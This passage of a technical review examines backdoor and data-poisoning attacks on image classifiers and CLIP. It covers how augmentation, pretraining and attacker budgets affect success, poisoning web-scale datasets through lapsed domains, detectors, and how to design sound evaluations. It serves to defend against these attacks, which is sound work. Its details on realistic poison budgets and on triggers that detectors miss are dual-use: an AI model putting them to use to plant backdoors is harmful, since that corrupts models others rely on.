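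| Setup | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 86% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Normalisation and augmentation | 1% | 11% |
| Features pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |

Data normalisation puts pixel values on a common scale, and the augmentation was random crops and horizontal flips. The hidden-trigger victim model already used normalisation, so augmentation probably caused its 58-point fall. Normalisation and augmentation were both new for the label-consistent attack. Its trigger was a 3×3 patch in one corner of the image, and a flip moves that patch while a crop can remove it.

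Augmentation also made the victim models more accurate. Clean accuracy rose from 77% to 84% for the AlexNet variant in the hidden-trigger test, and from 87% to 95% for a ResNet-18. Augmentation therefore raised clean accuracy while making a backdoor much less likely to work, contrary to the pattern among Yang and colleagues' six networks.

These results make it risky to compare two datasets when experimenters augmented only one of them, because the training procedure alone could produce a difference of 80 points.

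The evidence on optimisers is much weaker. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD, the standard method of updating weights in small steps, are significantly harder to poison than models trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They compared the optimisers on only two attacks, both triggerless, and used augmentation with each optimiser. Convex Polytope succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD (their main text gives 19% for SGD). Feature Collision, which moves altered images close to one test image in the network's features, succeeded more often with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%). With about 100 trials for each optimiser, that 9-point difference could be chance. Neither result shows how the optimiser affects backdoors, since both of their backdoor baselines already used SGD.

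### Training from scratch, fine-tuning and frozen features

Schwarzschild and colleagues also argue that networks may be less vulnerable when the pretraining and fine-tuning data don't overlap. In most of the original setups, the attacker poisoned the same dataset the network had been pretrained on. For a more realistic test, the researchers pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

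The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell from 69% to 25% with separate pretraining data, but this comparison also replaces AlexNet with ResNet-18. The attack's success rate was only 18% on a ResNet-18 in the original setup. Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 16%, but it was only 4% on a ResNet-18 without the new pretraining. For both attacks, the change of network can account for the whole apparent benefit of separate pretraining data.

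The label-consistent attack succeeded 80% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but only 2% of the time with fixed features pretrained on CIFAR-100. Fixed features and correct labels both make a small patch hard to learn.

Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a model trains from scratch, but they tested only pretrained networks. Their direct evidence is that AlexNet became easier to backdoor as they let more of its layers change. Yang and colleagues let all the weights change when they fine-tuned their pretrained networks, which were about as easy to backdoor as their ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Which layers remain trainable may therefore matter more than whether a network is pretrained, as the theory of fixed and learned features would suggest.

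Freezing most of a network isn't a reliable defence. The hidden-trigger attack is designed to work with frozen features. Subramanya and colleagues also report a 69.6% success rate for the ordinary patch attack on ViT-Base, apparently with only the final layer trainable. Their patch was 30×30 pixels, about 1.8% of a 224×224 image, which may have been large enough for the existing features to detect.

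A victim can also fine-tune a backdoored network on clean data after the attack. Truong and colleagues did this with a clean set about a quarter the size of the poisoned one. On Flowers, the success rate of the fixed square trigger fell from 75% to 8% on ResNet-50 and from 65% to 18% on NasNet. On CIFAR-10, no trigger succeeded more than 9% of the time after fine-tuning, and clean accuracy barely changed. In a separate test, however, some backdoors with more opaque whole-image triggers survived.

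## Judging the risk to a real dataset

The owner of a real dataset wants to know whether someone could backdoor a model trained on it, but a benchmark result covers only one attack, with one budget, against one model trained in one way on one dataset. A high success rate shows that this combination is vulnerable. If the rate is low, a different trigger, more altered images or another network might still have worked.

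### Datasets that stopped looking difficult

A dataset that resists the backdoor attacks in a benchmark may still be vulnerable to a different attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, two clean-label attacks, label-consistent and hidden-trigger, never succeeded on a VGG16 trained from scratch on Tiny-ImageNet with 250 altered images. Narcissus, a later clean-label attack, succeeded 86% of the time on the same dataset with 50. The two results don't conflict, because Narcissus had twice the perturbation bound and used a stronger trigger at test time.

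The zero success rates are also less certain than they look, because each came from only 25 trials. An attack with a true success rate of $p$ fails all 25 times with probability $(1-p)^{25}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 11%.

Dirty-label attacks can also work very well on Tiny-ImageNet. Karayalçin and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.0% for eight backdoored vision transformers. They left out models with a success rate below 90%, so this average shows that very effective backdoors are possible on the dataset but doesn't measure how often an attempt succeeds.

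The clearest example is the video dataset UCF-101, where Zhao and colleagues raised the backdoor success rate from about 1% to 82% by changing only the attack.

Given this history, the failure of a few older attacks is not enough reason to call a dataset safe. The history doesn't prove, however, that a better trigger will eventually work on every difficult dataset. Researchers are more likely to publish a new attack that works than one that doesn't, so the record probably overstates how often new triggers succeed.

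### How many images an attacker can place

An attack that works on a benchmark may not work in practice. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means altering 2,500 images. An experimenter can do this easily, but a real attacker has to get all of them into the victim's training set.

To see how hard this would be for a dataset collected through image searches, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), with an average of 8.3. The five largest sources together supplied between 20 and 36. The researchers therefore consider 10% of a class a large budget for a realistic attacker.

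By this standard, the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 is realistic, since it needed only 0.4% of the target class. Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet used 10%, a share that only the largest source for "dog" exceeded. The checkerboard attack on the ImageNet subset used 40%, more than the five largest sources combined supplied in any of the ten searches.

The case study is small and covers only common words. A search for a particular machine part or a rare plant might return mostly pictures from one manufacturer or one botanical garden. An attacker could also publish pictures on several websites. But a source that supplies 10% of a class is a threat only if an attacker controls it. Even then, the altered pictures must pass the collector's filters and keep their trigger through resizing and compression.

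### Web-scale image collections

The largest image collections have a different weakness, because their maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses with captions and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain registration lapses, the next owner of the domain can replace the pictures that later users download from it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could control in this way. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For 1,000 dollars, the share ranges from at least 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets according to the paper's text, but from 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table, which includes three newer datasets.

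The new owner of a domain can't change the captions or labels, but can create a false label by replacing the image. If they replace a picture of a bird with a picture of a truck, the truck gets the bird's label. An attacker who can't edit labels can therefore still carry out some dirty-label attacks on these datasets, rather than only clean-label ones.

Poisoning one particular class may be harder. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.32% of PubFig, one of the ten datasets, or about 190 of its 60,000 images. If those images were spread evenly, the attacker would control, on average, about half an image in a class of 150. Even the three-image Narcissus attack on PubFig would then depend on finding a person whose pictures happened to be concentrated on lapsed websites.

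Carlini and colleagues also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted single images without using a trigger, so they don't show that a backdoor would work on every picture containing a trigger.

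CLIP is a method that trains a model to match images with captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of its training data can give a backdoor attack an almost perfect success rate. They say ordinary classifiers generally require 1% to 10%, but this overstates the difference, since the checkerboard attack needed only 0.04% of CIFAR-10.

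As with language models, the number of altered images may be a better guide to risk than their share of the dataset. If so, larger training sets would be easier to attack because they offer more places to insert poisoned data, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* argues. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of poisoned captions, found a similar pattern in image-text data. As the dataset grew at a fixed poisoning rate, attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off.

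To check whether anyone had carried out such an attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one, but it belonged to a domain reseller and returned advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either, although they inspected only a few thousand of its millions of altered domains.

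The weakness still exists, although six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which let users confirm that a downloaded image is the one the maintainer originally saw. The three newer datasets in the paper's table had no such checks, and nearly all third-party download programs ignored the ones PubFig provided. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a follow-up to the five-billion-image LAION-5B, as another list of web addresses. LAION-5B was re-released in 2024 without its links to known child abuse images, but that change doesn't address lapsed domains. The price estimates date from 2022 and 2023, so they may be out of date.

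### Easy to plant, easy to detect?

A dataset in which backdoors are easy to plant may also be one in which they are easy to find. CLIP is an example. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have unusually few close neighbours in the model's internal representation. One of their detectors gives each image $q$ the score

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary image scores close to 1. If $d_k$ is 0.6 for a poisoned image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2.

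Detectors of this kind found the poisoned images with high accuracy and could clean CC3M in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They also found a backdoor in the original CC3M data that nobody seems to have planted, and a popular open-source model had learned it.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that have no added pattern. The creator of a model adds unrelated pictures to one class, for example fruit to the class "horse", and the trained model then classifies new pictures of fruit as horses.

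To detect such a backdoor, an inspector trains some clean and some backdoored models and measures how far the suspect model's outputs on a set of probe images are from those of the clean models. The detection score is the share of backdoored models the inspector catches plus the share of clean models the inspector clears, minus 1. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The table gives the scores for four kinds of probe image, all for ResNet-18 models with ordinary training.

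| Dataset | Attack success | Test images | Distorted test images | Generated images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Imagenette | 90% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 94% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people) | 96% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Attack success varied by only 6 points, while the score with generated images ranged from 0.86 to 0.07. Each score comes from 28 models, so 0.86 means 26 correct decisions and 0.07 means 15, one more than expected from guessing. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

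Much of the variation disappears if the inspector can choose the best probe images for each dataset. The scores are then 0.86, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.71. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the same 28 models used to choose the probe images. Still, VGGFace2 seems to be hard for only some versions of the detector.

We can learn little from these results about an attacker who poisons images on the web. Berta and colleagues assume that the model's creator plants the backdoor and that the inspector has the full clean dataset and the exact training recipe. For CIFAR-10, the creator added 2,500 images, an entire group of related CIFAR-100 classes, to the target class.

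Low detection scores need the same caution as low attack success rates. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests a detector that uses unrelated images to try to reconstruct a backdoored CLIP model's trigger. With 100 images, the reconstructed trigger worked 1% of the time on the action dataset UCF101 and 100% of the time on ImageNet. With 1,000 images, it worked 83.7% and 99.7% of the time, respectively. Most of the apparent difference between the datasets came from giving the detector too few images.

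The type of trigger can also matter more than the dataset. Karayalçin and colleagues searched the weights of vision transformers for signs of a backdoor. Their method easily found WaNet and BppAttack but completely missed a patch attack. The results were roughly the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Removing a backdoor is a separate problem. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that most defences worked much less well on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. They also fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 models on clean images. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning first increased and then fell sharply, so a backdoor planted with more poisoned images was sometimes easier to remove.

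They explain this using the label-consistent attack as an example. Before fine-tuning, the model classified 99% of the clean images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning therefore had more to correct at the higher rate and changed the weights more. At 10%, this attack also alters every training image of the target class, so fine-tuning on the clean images probably taught the model to recognise that class without the trigger.

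### Designing a sound evaluation

An evaluation should report the poison count, the global and target-class poisoning rates, and the size and strength of the trigger in training and at test time. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, enlarging the hidden-trigger patch from 3×3 to 5×5 to 8×8 pixels raised the success rate from 20% to 33% to 69%, so a reader can't interpret these rates without knowing the patch size.

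Every attack needs a control, which is a model trained without poisoned images and tested with the same trigger at the same strength.

Repeated runs should use new random weights and a new choice of altered images. Wu and colleagues note that results often fluctuate a great deal when experimenters repeat an attack, since the choice of images changes. For trials that either succeed or fail, the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $N$ trials is

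$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for ten trials and 5 points for 100. The original CIFAR-10 test of the hidden-trigger attack used ten class pairs. Testing thousands of images doesn't make up for a small number of runs, because all the images in a run share one trained model.

The evaluation should cover several target classes and report the full range of results, because success can vary widely between individual pictures and targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a triggerless attack on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to move each into each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations succeeded in all eight trials and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

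Xu and colleagues exclude backdoors from their study because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the trigger. Even so, a backdoor attack's average success can hide differences between target classes. They recommend judging an attack by its hardest targets, which makes sense for measuring how powerful the attack is. The owner of a dataset should look at the easiest targets, since an attacker can choose which class to target.

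The tester should try the strongest attacks available, including at least one with a trigger optimised for the dataset. The tester should also use the model, pretrained weights, augmentation and number of passes that the owner will use, because any of them can change the result by tens of points.

An experiment meant to explain a difference should change one property at a time. To test the effect of the number of classes, for example, an experimenter could remove classes while keeping the target class and its altered images the same. This also shrinks the dataset and raises the global rate, so a second version should keep the total size constant by adding images to the remaining non-target classes. Both versions should use the same number of weight updates.

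### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company has collected 15,000 images at 224×224 pixels, 300 in each of 50 classes, and will use them to fine-tune all the weights of a pretrained model. Each altered image adds 0.0067 percentage points to the global poisoning rate and, in a clean-label attack, 0.33 percentage points to the target-class rate.

| Poison count | Global rate | Target-class rate, clean-label | Target-class rate, dirty-label |
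|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 120 | 0.8% | 40% | 29% |
| 300 | 2% | 100% | 50% |
| 750 | 5% | Impossible | 71% |

If the images came from searches like those in the Google case study, and the same proportions held for 300 results, the largest source would supply 15 to 42 images of a class. The five largest together would supply 60 to 108.

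Four published clean-label results are close enough to the company's case to be useful for comparison. The last three columns of the next table show how many of the company's images the attacker would have to alter to match each published budget.

| Published result | Success rate | Same count | Same target-class rate | Same global rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger, UCF-101 | 82% | 30 | 90 | 45 |
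| Checkerboard, ImageNet subset, pretrained networks | 79–85% | Impossible (520) | 120 | 60 |
| Narcissus, PubFig | 99.9% | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Label-consistent and hidden-trigger, CIFAR-10 subset | 5% and 10% | 25 | 30 | 150 |

The first two results are the most relevant. Both come from pretrained networks that the experimenters fine-tuned at 224×224 pixels. UCF-101 also has small classes, but it contains videos. The ImageNet subset contains photographs, but its classes are four times as large as the company's, and the networks had already been trained on those classes. Together, the results suggest that a strong clean-label attack might need between 30 and 120 images. An attacker who controlled several large sources could probably place that many, but it is uncertain whether one source would be enough.

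The Narcissus result suggests that far fewer images could be enough. PubFig has the same resolution and even smaller classes, but the experiment had no separate control for the amplified trigger used at test time. The result is a good reason to include Narcissus in the company's own tests, but it is too weak to support an estimate of how many images an attacker would need.

The last row looks like the best match. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on ten classes of 250 images and altered 25 images, a tenth of the target class. (These success rates are for an attacker who knows the network. The paper's appendix gives 3% and 2% for what appears to be the same test.) But their images were 32×32 pixels, they retrained only the final layer, and they limited changes to 8/255. If the company also retrained only the final layer, the low rates would be informative about those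 two attacks only, so they are not evidence that the dataset is safe.

Other results apply only under particular conditions. Doan and colleagues' patch attack worked well on pretrained networks with Tiny-ImageNet, but it used false labels and up to 10% of the data. Ten percent of this dataset would be 1,500 images, five times the size of a class. The attack is relevant if outsiders supply both the images and the labels in bulk. The checkerboard attack with 20 images on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about this dataset, because the images were much smaller and the networks started from random weights. The CLIP results concern pretraining on millions of captioned images. They matter to the company because its pretrained model could already contain a backdoor when it arrives.

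The company can learn more by testing its own setup. It could run four attacks (the checkerboard, Narcissus, a trigger optimised for its own data and a plain patch), each with 3, 15, 30, 60 and 120 altered images. Five target classes and three runs of each combination would make 300 fine-tuning runs, plus the controls. If the controls misclassify 10% of ordinary images and spread their errors evenly, about 0.2% of images from other classes will land in any given target class, so a success rate of 5% would be a real effect.

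The company can then compare the number of images each source supplied with the smallest number at which any attack works. If an attack works with 30 images and one website supplied 40 images of a class, the company should inspect that website's images or use fewer of them.
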